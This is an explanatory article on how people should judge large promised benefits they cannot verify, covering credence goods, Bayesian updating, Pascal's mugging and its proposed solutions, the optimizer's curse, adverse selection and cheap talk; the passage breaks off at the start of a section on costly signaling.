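# How people judge offers of huge benefit from sources they cannot verify

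## What does it mean to be offered a benefit one cannot check?

An unverifiable offer is a promise of benefit that the recipient cannot confirm, with reasonable effort or expense, before committing something. For example, a stranger asks for 1,000 dollars now and promises 1,000,000 dollars in a year. The source of the offer can also be a company or an AI system, and the recipient can be a whole institution.

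In advance-fee fraud, the victim makes a small payment to release a large sum that does not exist. People who invest in a young company also pay a small sum now in the hope of a large one later, and some of those investments pay off. So the recipient cannot tell from this structure alone whether an offer is genuine.

### What the recipient may be unable to check

A stranger who offers a million dollars may not have the money or any way of getting it, or he may have it and not intend to hand it over. For example, an inventor who sincerely expects his machine to make everyone rich intends to pay but can't, while a wealthy swindler could pay but won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* draws the same distinction, describing trust as relying on people to be competent at something and willing to do it, while remaining vulnerable to them if they fail.

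Evidence that a stranger has the money he offers is often poor evidence that he intends to hand it over, and vice versa. A bank statement, for example, is evidence of his means but tells the recipient very little about his plans. Payment requires both, so the chances multiply. If the recipient thinks there is a one in ten chance that the stranger has the money, and a one in ten chance that he would hand it over if he had it, the chance of being paid is one in a hundred.

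A source can be able and willing to deliver exactly what it promised and still leave the recipient worse off. The million might arrive on the agreed day but turn out to be the proceeds of a robbery, and the recipient would have to explain it to the police. Motive therefore matters even when delivery is certain. The philosopher Russell Hardin held that people are trustworthy when their own interest in a relationship leads them to look after the other person's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not trust him if they knew his motive.

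### Goods judged before use, in use, or never

How long the recipient stays ignorant depends on what is offered. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the stock examples. Petrol is an ordinary good, whose characteristics everybody knows. Clothes are search goods, which the shopper inspects before paying. Wine is an experience good, which the buyer judges by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards.

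Car repair is the usual example of a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that if a mechanic replaces the whole engine when a small adjustment would have done, the car runs just as well and the driver notices nothing. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, describe a customer who can judge whether the service was sufficient to fix the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. Some economists use the term more loosely, for any quality that is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as whether a fleet caught its tuna by dolphin-friendly methods.

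The stranger's million is mostly an experience good, because the recipient will know in a year whether the money has arrived, though by then the 1,000 is gone. Whether the money was obtained legally is closer to a credence quality, since the recipient may never find out.

People who buy credence goods cannot learn the rate of cheating from their own experience. Researchers measure it by sending in customers whose needs they already know. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) collects the results. One patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In a study of taxi rides, about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour and 11% charged more than the distance justified. Insurance agents in India recommended suitable products as little as 5% of the time. These are ordinary transactions, unlike a stranger's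 offer of millions. Language models sold as a service may be another example. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that buyers cannot easily verify what they pay for, and that providers have a significant financial incentive to exploit this.

A partial check can change how a seller cheats without stopping the cheating. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example of a car mechanic, if the customer cannot see the repair and pays only when the car runs, a dishonest mechanic does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer do this, so he does best by making an expensive repair that the car did not need.

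Dulleck and colleagues tested the remedies on 936 participants, who played buyers and sellers in a laboratory market. In some versions sellers were liable, so they had to supply something good enough to solve the buyer's problem. In others the buyer could verify which quality the seller had supplied, so the seller could not charge for a better one. Theory predicted that either rule alone would make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability helped the market a lot, but verifiability made little or no difference. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers often still supplied too little.

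### Two ways of being wrong

False acceptance is taking up an offer that will not deliver what the source promised, and false refusal is turning down one that would have delivered. False acceptance is easier to notice, because someone who accepts wrongly loses money, while someone who refuses wrongly usually never learns what would have happened.

Experiments can detect some of these refusals. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested people and language models in credence-goods markets. Most human buyers approached human experts even without protective rules, and encountered relatively little fraud. Yet roughly 20% of human buyers avoided human experts even under liability, when the expert had to solve their problem. Some of those refusals may not have been mistakes, because liability doesn't stop an expert from overcharging, but it does remove the worst outcome, paying for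 a repair that doesn't work.

Other things equal, a recipient who gets stricter will accept fewer false offers and refuse more genuine ones. Surgeons have long faced a similar trade-off with appendicitis. A missed case can end in a rupture, so many of them prefer to operate when in doubt. According to an older Scientific American report, *Misdiagnoses of Appendicitis on the Rise*, nearly a quarter of the appendices removed from women of childbearing age were healthy. Office email has the same problem. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, describes a leaderboard for reporting suspicious messages that outperformed training and warnings but needed careful calibration to limit false alarms.

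The "other things equal" matters because people can also get better at telling good from bad. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes the two kinds of case, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they call something fake. Someone who only becomes more suspicious catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine cases. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) applied this to analysts who took a course on spotting synthetic pictures. Their sensitivity clearly improved, by 0.36 (p = 0.003). Their criterion moved by 0.12 towards calling images fake, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). So the analysts mostly learned to see the difference, rather than just becoming more suspicious.

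An overall accuracy score does not show whether people more often trust phishing emails or reject legitimate ones. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) reports accuracy separately for each type of email. In most of its workplace themes, participants classified legitimate emails more accurately than phishing emails, so they leaned towards accepting what they received.

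### What the offer is worth

Which way a recipient ought to lean depends on what each error costs. Write B for the benefit, c for the cost of accepting, and p for the probability that the source delivers. The recipient pays c whatever happens and receives B with probability p, so the expected value of accepting, meaning the average result over many such offers, is

pB − c.

The expected gain from accepting is above zero when p, the chance of payment, is greater than the break-even probability c/B, the cost divided by the benefit. For the stranger's offer, c/B is 1,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.001. A recipient who puts the chance of payment at one in 500 expects to gain 1,000 on average by accepting, while one who puts it at one in 10,000 expects to lose 900.

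The threshold is so low because accepting a false offer loses only 1,000, while refusing a genuine one forgoes a net gain of 999,000. Someone would have to accept 999 false offers to lose as much as they would miss by refusing one genuine offer.

The same arithmetic limits how much a check is worth. Suppose the recipient is exactly at break-even, and an investigator could reveal the truth for certain. One time in a thousand, the recipient would then accept and gain 999,000 dollars; the rest of the time he would refuse and lose nothing. The check is therefore worth 999 dollars on average, and less at any other value of p. If the investigator charges 5,000 dollars, the recipient does better to decide without the check. This is what "at acceptable cost" means in the definition of an unverifiable offer. The recipient may well be able to find out the truth about the stranger, but only by paying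 more than it is worth for a 1,000-dollar decision.

The recipient may be unable to check that the 1,000 fee is all they can lose. If accepting also brings a 1% chance of losing 500,000, the expected cost rises by 5,000, five times the fee, and the break-even probability rises from 0.001 to 0.006.

The source controls B, so it can lower the break-even probability, c/B, without offering any more evidence. The stranger cuts it to 0.0001 by promising ten million. The puzzle known as Pascal's mugging arises from this.

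### Where the probability comes from

The recipient still needs a value for p. The natural starting point is the base rate, the share of offers of this kind that turn out to be true. Evidence about the particular offer then moves the estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

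odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the offer is true than if it is false. For a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

In an invented example, one in 10,000 offers like the stranger's is genuine, so the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. The stranger produces a letter from a bank confirming that the money exists. If 80% of genuine sources can produce such a letter and 4% of false ones can forge it, the likelihood ratio is 80/4, or 20. The new odds are 20 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.002. The letter has raised the probability from well below break-even to twice break-even.

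It helps to run a million such offers through three different policies. A hundred of them are genuine.

| Policy | False acceptances | False refusals | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every offer | 999,900 | 0 | −900,000,000 |
| Accept only with a bank letter | 39,996 | 20 | +39,924,000 |
| Refuse every offer | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Demanding the letter turns a ruinous policy into a profitable one, but it means rejecting 20 genuine offers from people who couldn't produce it. It also still means accepting nearly 40,000 false offers, about 500 for every genuine one accepted. People who hear that a letter is 20 times likelier to come from an honest source tend to commit the base-rate fallacy and conclude that a source who produces one is probably honest, which here would be far from true.

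The result is also sensitive to the assumed numbers. If 40% of false sources can forge the letter, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, the probability falls to about 0.0002, and accepting loses 800 on average. The same happens if the letter is as hard to forge as before but only one offer in 100,000 is genuine. In practice, recipients seldom know to within a factor of ten how many false sources could forge the letter or how many offers are genuine. Bayes' rule shows that the decision depends on these numbers but does not supply them.

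### Sound judgements that end in a loss

With the original numbers, the recipient who accepts on the strength of the letter will lose the 1,000 about 499 times in 500, but the decision is still sound if the numbers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about trust, which it calls justified when, for instance, it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted person really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded. Likewise, someone who accepts with no evidence has judged badly even if they happen to be paid.

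Expected value is an average, so it is little help to someone who runs out of money before an offer pays off. A person with savings of 50,000 dollars who accepted fifty of these offers, each with its letter, would have about a 90% chance of losing everything. For that person, 1,000 dollars is worth more as the savings shrink, so pB − c overstates the appeal of accepting. An institution that can absorb several hundred losses is in a better position to follow the formula.

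A single loss is also very weak evidence of whether the recipient judged well. Someone who accepts with the letter loses 99.8% of the time, and someone who accepts without asking for anything loses 99.99% of the time, so a loss is almost equally likely under either policy. Telling the two recipients apart by their results would take a record of hundreds of decisions, and with a credence good even a long record might not be enough.

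## Should a larger promise be believed less?

If a recipient's estimate of the probability that the source will deliver stays fixed while the source keeps raising the promised benefit, the recipient will eventually accept. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is enough reason to lead a religious life.

### The mugger's argument

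The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people by magic if refused. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with that many layers, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

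In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back 100 livres the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will at about one in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100, and doubts that he even has that much.

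The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange. Pascal would give up the equivalent of one happy day for an expected 100, so he hands over the wallet.

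If Pascal makes a mistake, it is probably in his answer to that question. He had insisted that his belief in a promise of money depended on its size, but he gave a single probability for magical promises of every size and let the mugger choose the size afterwards.

The mugger's argument has four premises:

- The recipient gives the promise some probability above zero.
- Benefits have no ceiling, so for any benefit there is another a thousand times as good.
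- The recipient accepts whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost.
- As the promise grows, its probability does not fall fast enough to cancel the growth.

If all four are true, a stranger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh any fixed doubt. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the chances cancel out, because the mugger was just as likely to kill the people after taking the money. Another reader answered that people do what they say more often than chance would predict. With numbers this large, even a tiny difference between those chances would determine the decision.

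### How fast must belief fall?

Suppose the recipient's belief follows p(B) = kB^(−a), where k and a are fixed numbers. The number a measures how fast belief falls as the promise grows. If a is 1, a promise ten times as large is a tenth as likely to come true. The expected gain before costs is B times p(B), or

kB^(1−a).

Suppose the probability a recipient assigns to a promise of size B is proportional to 1/B^a. The promise's expected value, which is its size times that probability, then shrinks as B grows if a is above 1, and grows if a is below 1. For example, suppose the recipient gives a promise of 10,000 dollars a 5% chance, for an expected value of 500 dollars, and the source then multiplies the promise by a hundred. The expected value stays at 500 dollars if the recipient lowers the chance to 0.05%, falls if they lower it further, and rises if they lower it less.

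| a | Chance at 10,000 | Chance at 1,000,000 | Expected gain at 10,000 | Expected gain at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 500 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 500 | 50 |

If accepting costs 1,000 dollars, all three recipients refuse the promise of 10,000. The one whose a is 0.5 accepts promises above 40,000, but the other two refuse every larger promise.

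The philosopher Michael Huemer (2024) argues in *Don't Be a Sucker* that Pascal's mugging and the emails in which a Nigerian prince offers 3 million dollars for help in moving 30 million both fail because the larger the sum, the less likely the story. But a larger promise is less attractive only if belief falls by a greater factor than the promise grows. The larger sum is less likely in every row of the table, including the one where it is ten times as attractive.

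In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger promises Pascal 20,000 livres in return for the 10 in his wallet. Pascal could refuse even if his belief in the mugger fell fairly slowly as the promise grew. The promise had grown 200-fold, from 100 livres, but his belief only had to drop from one in 1,000 to below one in 2,000. If his belief had fallen in inverse proportion to the square root of the promise, the mugger could still have won him over by promising more than a million livres.

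Yudkowsky's argument that belief falls too slowly as promises grow relies on Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It halves the prior probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit that a computer program needs to describe it, so 20 extra bits reduce the probability by a factor of about a million. But very large numbers can have very short descriptions, such as 3↑↑↑3, which takes five characters to write.

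Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2013, in *Pascal's Muggle*, with a stranger who offers to save lives for five dollars. If the stranger offers to save 10^100 lives, the recipient can reply that a magician who runs whole universes takes more than 332 bits to describe, which reduces the probability of his claim by a factor of 10^100. That reply fails if the stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives, because his story would have to take about 10^100 bits to describe to be improbable enough, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Yudkowsky therefore considers Bostrom's number too small to raise the real problem. He would readily put the chance that a random person is such a magician below one in 10^18.

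The difficulty extends beyond muggers. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, with a computable lower bound on those probabilities. If the agent's utility is computable and has no upper limit, the payoffs of some of these hypotheses grow faster than any computable function, and therefore faster than the probabilities shrink. Infinitely many terms in the expected-value sum are then at least 1 in size, so the sum does not converge. The agent therefore has no expected value for any untried action and cannot compare paying the mugger with refusing.

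### Who makes very large promises?

How fast belief ought to fall depends on who makes promises of each size. Let h be the share of honest sources, here meaning those who would deliver, among all the sources of such offers. Let f(B) be the share of honest sources who promise B, and g(B) the share of dishonest sources who do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a source who promises B is honest are

h·f(B) / ((1 − h)·g(B)).

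Honest sources promise only what they can give, and few people can give away a million dollars, so the probability f that an honest source offers a benefit of size B becomes small when B is large. A dishonest source never has to pay, so he can add a zero to make the offer more tempting. The probability g that a dishonest source offers B therefore stays high or even rises, and the odds that the source is honest fall.

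In an invented example, 5% of sources are honest, and a tenth of both honest and dishonest sources promise 10,000 dollars. That promise is no evidence either way, so a source that makes it still has a 5% chance of being honest. If one in 1,000 honest sources promises a million dollars, but one in five dishonest sources does, the odds that someone who promises a million is honest are about 1 to 3,800. The expected gain is then about 263 dollars, compared with 500 for the smaller promise.

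If honest sources are rare, and f falls as B^(−s) while g falls as B^(−t), then a is roughly s − t. If liars promise every size equally often, t is zero, so a larger promise is worth less only if s is above 1.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that even a mugger with the power to kill vast numbers of people would do better to exaggerate it and ask for more money, say six or ten dollars. Once the number is too large to check, it no longer helps distinguish real powers from invented ones. Another reader replied that a tiny chance of honesty is still enough if the number is 3↑↑↑3, and the formula supports this. The share g can never exceed 1, so liars can only lower the odds by a limited factor. Any further fall has to come from f, but nobody knows how often real magicians make promises that large.

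### A penalty for claims of unusual influence

*Pascal's Muggle*, by Yudkowsky, sets out the economist Robin Hanson's reason why belief should fall in proportion to the size of the promise. If a few people decide the fate of X others, most of those X people are not in that position. Even if ten people share responsibility for each fate, and each fate depends on ten separate decisions, a randomly chosen person has at most 100 chances in X of being a decider. A stranger who says that five dollars will save X lives is claiming that the recipient is one of these rare people. The penalty on belief makes a equal to 1, so X cancels out of the expected value, and the recipient need only consider how strong the stranger's evidence is.

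Yudkowsky's main objection is that for large enough X, no evidence could be strong enough to justify believing the promise. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky in front of everyone in the street. A recipient who started with a probability of one in 10^(10^100) must still refuse, because his neurons are more likely to have rearranged themselves to fake the scene. He would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that humanity could one day create that many people.

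With smaller numbers, evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky estimates a prior probability of about one in 10^68 that the people who have lived on Earth so far would decide the fate of 10^80 future lives. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes take in around a million bits a second. He finds the penalty unsatisfactory but sees no better prior than one that combines it with the penalty for complexity.

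Hanson's argument is also about influence over other people. Bostrom's mugger promises the happy days to Pascal himself, so the rarity of influential people is no direct reason to doubt the promise.

One could also adopt the penalty as a starting assumption, without Hanson's argument for it. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this, while admitting that it looks like motivated reasoning, since one would be choosing a belief to avoid unwelcome consequences. The essay compares the penalty to Occam's razor, which people also accept without proof because they could learn nothing without it. One commenter replied that many other assumptions would allow learning too, such as a preference for simplicity with one arbitrary exception. The essay's author had no good answer.

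### Treating the promise as a rough estimate

*Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (Karnofsky, 2011) treats the promised benefit as a noisy measurement. Karnofsky wrote it for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in answer to donors who multiplied rough guesses together and gave wherever the product was largest. In one example, he compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. It seems fairly clear that the older one should rank higher. The website BeerAdvocate deals with a similar problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. That method would give the new restaurant a score of about 3.97 and the older one about 4.70.

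For the mugging, Karnofsky assumes that the values of possible actions follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action has value X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the prior and the claim, in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the claim a weight of 1/X², so the expected value is

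X/(X² + 1).

After this adjustment, a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. This fall corresponds to a value of *a* close to 2 in the earlier formula.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* argues that the result depends heavily on the bell curve. On Karnofsky's curve, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is around 10^22 times less likely than an average one. Someone with this prior has practically ruled out large benefits before hearing any claim. The conclusion is weaker under a log-normal prior, which gives very large values more probability.

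The same essay gives an example that doesn't rely on a bell curve. An invention has a 50% chance of a benefit of 1 and a one in 10,000 chance of a benefit of 100. A researcher then estimates the benefit at 100, a result four times as likely if the benefit really is 100 as if it isn't. The modest benefit still contributes 12.5 times as much to the expected value as the large one. But if the large benefit were 10,000, with the same probability and evidence, it would contribute eight times as much as the modest one. The adjustment protects the recipient only if larger benefits are sufficiently less likely to begin with, which is the point in dispute.

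### A ceiling on value

If there is a ceiling on how much a benefit can be worth, the mugger can't keep raising the value of his offer. Pascal gave him a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, so Pascal would have kept his wallet if nothing could be worth more to him than 10 quadrillion happy days. De Blanc's proof gives some support to a ceiling, because in his setting a computable utility function has well-defined expected values only if it is bounded. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded that allowing unbounded utilities is irrational. Others allow them and accept that some gambles have no numerical expected value.

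*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works less than one time in 10^21, and dies that night. Someone who puts a ceiling on the value of extra years would stop before then, but would have to refuse a swap that looks like a bargain, with ten times as many years for a slightly lower probability.

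Someone who believes that the value of extra years has a ceiling must at some point refuse to accept even a slightly lower probability in exchange for more years, however many. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They call it recklessness to give up any sure benefit for a chance, however small, of a large enough one. They prove that the only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

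A limit on how valuable a benefit can be is easier to accept for money than for other people's welfare. A second billion dollars changes little for someone who already has one, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of suffering become less bad as they add up. They also find that the best choice for someone who accepts such a limit can depend on events in distant places that he cannot affect.

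### Ignoring very small chances

A recipient could also treat the probability that the mugger will keep the promise as zero. In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in response to another paradox about expected value, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this policy however high the stakes. He argues that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility are very likely to end up needlessly poor.

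*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that some lotteries contain only small probabilities, which is a problem for a policy of ignoring them. If a lottery has a billion equally likely results, all of them valuable, someone who ignored every one-in-a-billion chance would think a ticket worthless. The policy therefore needs a way to tell which small probabilities to ignore, and the paper argues that one kind of procedure for doing this brings back the verdicts the policy was supposed to avoid.

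People also have good reason to act on some very small probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of building collapses, which are rare (perhaps one in a million years of use, or fewer) largely because engineers work hard to prevent them. Pilots rehearse emergencies they will probably never face. The engineers and pilots base their numbers on records of past failures, while Pascal had no such records and made his number up. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues for sometimes treating very low probabilities as zero because of what we can know about them, which seems more promising than relying on their size alone.

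### Allowing for one's own mistakes

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him about a gang of muggers who ask people how likely they think the gang is to be honest, then offer whatever reward makes the deal attractive. The size of the promise therefore depends on the victim's answer, not on what the mugger can deliver. Arnauld also doubts that Pascal can judge such probabilities accurately, and whether the deal is worth taking depends on whether the probability is one in 10^16 or one in 10^19.

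In Arnauld's simplest model, half of all muggers deserve a probability of one in 10^16 of keeping their promise, and the other half deserve one in 10^20. Pascal can't tell them apart better than chance, so he should always use the average, about one in 2 × 10^16. Every mugger offers a deal that looks to Pascal to be worth 1.5 times its cost. If the mugger seems to be one of the more honest ones, Pascal overestimates the probability by a factor of about two, and the deal is really worth only 0.75 times its cost. If the mugger seems to be one of the less honest ones, Pascal underestimates the probability, and the deal is worth about 7,500 times its cost. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who look more honest and pay the ones who look less honest, which even he finds bizarre.

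In a more realistic model, Pascal's estimates can be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction. The true probabilities centre on one in 10^16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his errors have a standard deviation of three. Russell calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of one in 10^12 by 225. He should therefore refuse an offer that looks worth 100 times its cost but accept one that looks worth 1,000 times its cost.

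The 225 appears to be a slip. Using the reciprocal of the variance in the formula, instead of the variance, produces that number. With the variance, Pascal should multiply that estimate by about 2.6 and accept both offers, because the rare muggers who are far more honest than they look account for most of the average. He should still discount an estimate of one in 10^10 by a factor of about nine. The correction doesn't change Russell's main conclusion that any discount of this kind is finite, so a large enough promise still outweighs it.

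### Choosing the best of many offers

A recipient who chooses among several offers has a further reason for doubt, even if every source is sincere. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if none of the estimates is biased. An option is more likely to rank first if its estimate happens to be too high.

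*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value, and for the best option that difference averages zero.

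If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. Suppose ten offers are each worth 100,000 dollars, and the recipient's estimates have a standard error of 40,000. The offer with the highest estimate will seem worth about 162,000 on average. A recipient who pays 130,000 for it would then expect a profit of about 32,000 but lose 30,000.

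The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler reported in a 2007 correction that their original simulation had overstated this reduction. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 they first reported.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that picking the option with the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision, but taking that estimate at face value is a mistake. This matters for unchecked offers because the recipient can also refuse them all, and an inflated estimate makes refusing look like a worse choice than it is.

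This effect favors the vaguest offers most. Suppose ten offers are equally good, and the recipient can estimate the value of nine to within about $10,000 but the tenth only to within $100,000. The vague offer will look best about 44% of the time, and when it does, the recipient will overestimate its value by about $90,000 on average. A dishonest source can gain even more, because he can choose the size of the error.

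Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, much as Karnofsky does, and comparing the results. This removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where one gets the prior.

### Ordinary and astronomical promises

Yudkowsky came to regret the phrase "Pascal's mugging" because people began to apply it to any proposal with high stakes, whether or not its probability was low. A voter in a close election has roughly one chance in N of deciding a result that affects N people. That chance is small, but the stakes are large enough to make up for it, and even the defender of a dogmatic penalty accepts it as a reason to vote.

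Most large promises of money resemble the election more than the mugging. Some people do have a million dollars to give or invest, and a recipient may be able to find out how often promises of that size come true. In this range, a need not be above 1. If honest sources promise large sums about as often as dishonest ones do, a promise of a million deserves nearly as much belief as a promise of 10,000, and is worth far more. A ceiling on value or a rule about tiny probabilities rarely matters here, because one chance in 500 is not tiny and a million dollars is far below any plausible ceiling.

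There is no record of anyone keeping an astronomical promise, so the recipient has to assume a value for *a*, and that assumption determines the answer. Refusing the mugger seems right to almost everyone, but philosophers disagree about why, and each of their reasons causes problems in some other case.

The Nigerian prince's offer of 30 million dollars is ordinary by this standard, because some people do have that much money. His email deserves to be ignored because swindlers send far more of these emails than real princes do, and a recipient can learn this without answering any philosophical questions.

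## What does an offer reveal about whoever makes it?

A recipient can learn something just from being made an offer. A man who could really turn $1,000 into $1,000,000 within a year would probably ask people who know him for the $1,000 first, and he would need to give them only a small share of the million. If he asks a stranger, either the people who know him have turned him down or he has no such scheme. The stranger can therefore sensibly ask, "If this is so good, why is he offering it to me?" Economists have worked out when that question has a reassuring answer.

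### Why the owner is selling

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked this question about used cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded him a Nobel prize, called the article probably the most important in its field. In his numerical example, converted here to dollars, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with all values equally likely. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold, but only the owner knows how good the car is.

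At a price of 2,000, every owner would sell. The average car would be worth 1,000 to its owner and 1,500 to a buyer, so nobody would pay 2,000. At 1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars would keep them, and the average car still on sale would be worth only 1,125 to a buyer. At any lower price p, the cars on sale would be worth an average of 3p/4 to buyers, so no one would buy a car.

Economists use the term "adverse selection" for situations in which the people most eager to make a deal are the worst ones to make it with. Insurers face this problem because customers know more about their own health than the insurers do. According to a textbook Akerlof quotes, insurers tend to look more carefully at people who apply without being approached by an agent.

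Buyers in this example are right to refuse at every price, but everyone ends up worse off because each sale would have created an average of 500 dollars of value. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

The result depends on how much more the buyer values the car. If each car were worth two and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, every owner would sell at 2,000, and buyers would pay that because the cars would be worth 2,500 to them on average. So one reassuring answer to "why me?" is that the recipient can make much better use of what is offered than the source can. Another is that the source has a reason to sell unrelated to quality, such as moving abroad. Unless he is already very rich, the stranger with the million can hardly give the first answer, because money is worth about as much to him as to the recipient.

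### Words that cost nothing

The source can also simply say that the offer is genuine. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and commit nobody to anything. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that if the sender wants a "yes" whether or not the offer is genuine, the recipient learns nothing from cheap talk. If some phrase made recipients more willing to accept, every dishonest source would start using it. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an employer who asks applicants whether they are good workers and hears "yes" from all of them.

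Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between, where the two sides want partly the same thing. Suppose a firm asks an adviser how much to spend on a project. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 dollars, and only the adviser knows it. He always wants the firm to spend 10,000 dollars more than the right amount. If the firm believed whatever figure he gave, he would add 10,000 dollars to the right amount, so the firm can't rely on his exact figures.

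He can still truthfully tell the firm whether the right amount is above or below 30,000. The firm then spends the average for that range, which is 65,000 if he says "above" and 15,000 if he says "below". If the right amount is exactly 30,000, he would like the firm to spend 40,000, which is halfway between 15,000 and 65,000, so he doesn't care which he says. If it is lower he prefers 15,000, and if it is higher he prefers 65,000, so he has no reason to lie. With a bias of 10,000, he can't credibly say anything more precise than this. If his bias were 25,000 or more, he couldn't credibly say anything.

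Even a seller who cares only about making a sale can sometimes give a buyer useful information. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer wants at most one. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, and telling the truth raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But if he earned slightly more on one of them, he would have a reason to recommend it even if it were worse. A source is most believable on questions where the answer makes no difference to him, but it does matter to him whether his offer is accepted.

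### Signals that cost a liar more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how an action can be credible when words are not. In his example, extra schooling signals that someone is a good worker only because good workers find schooling easier than others do.

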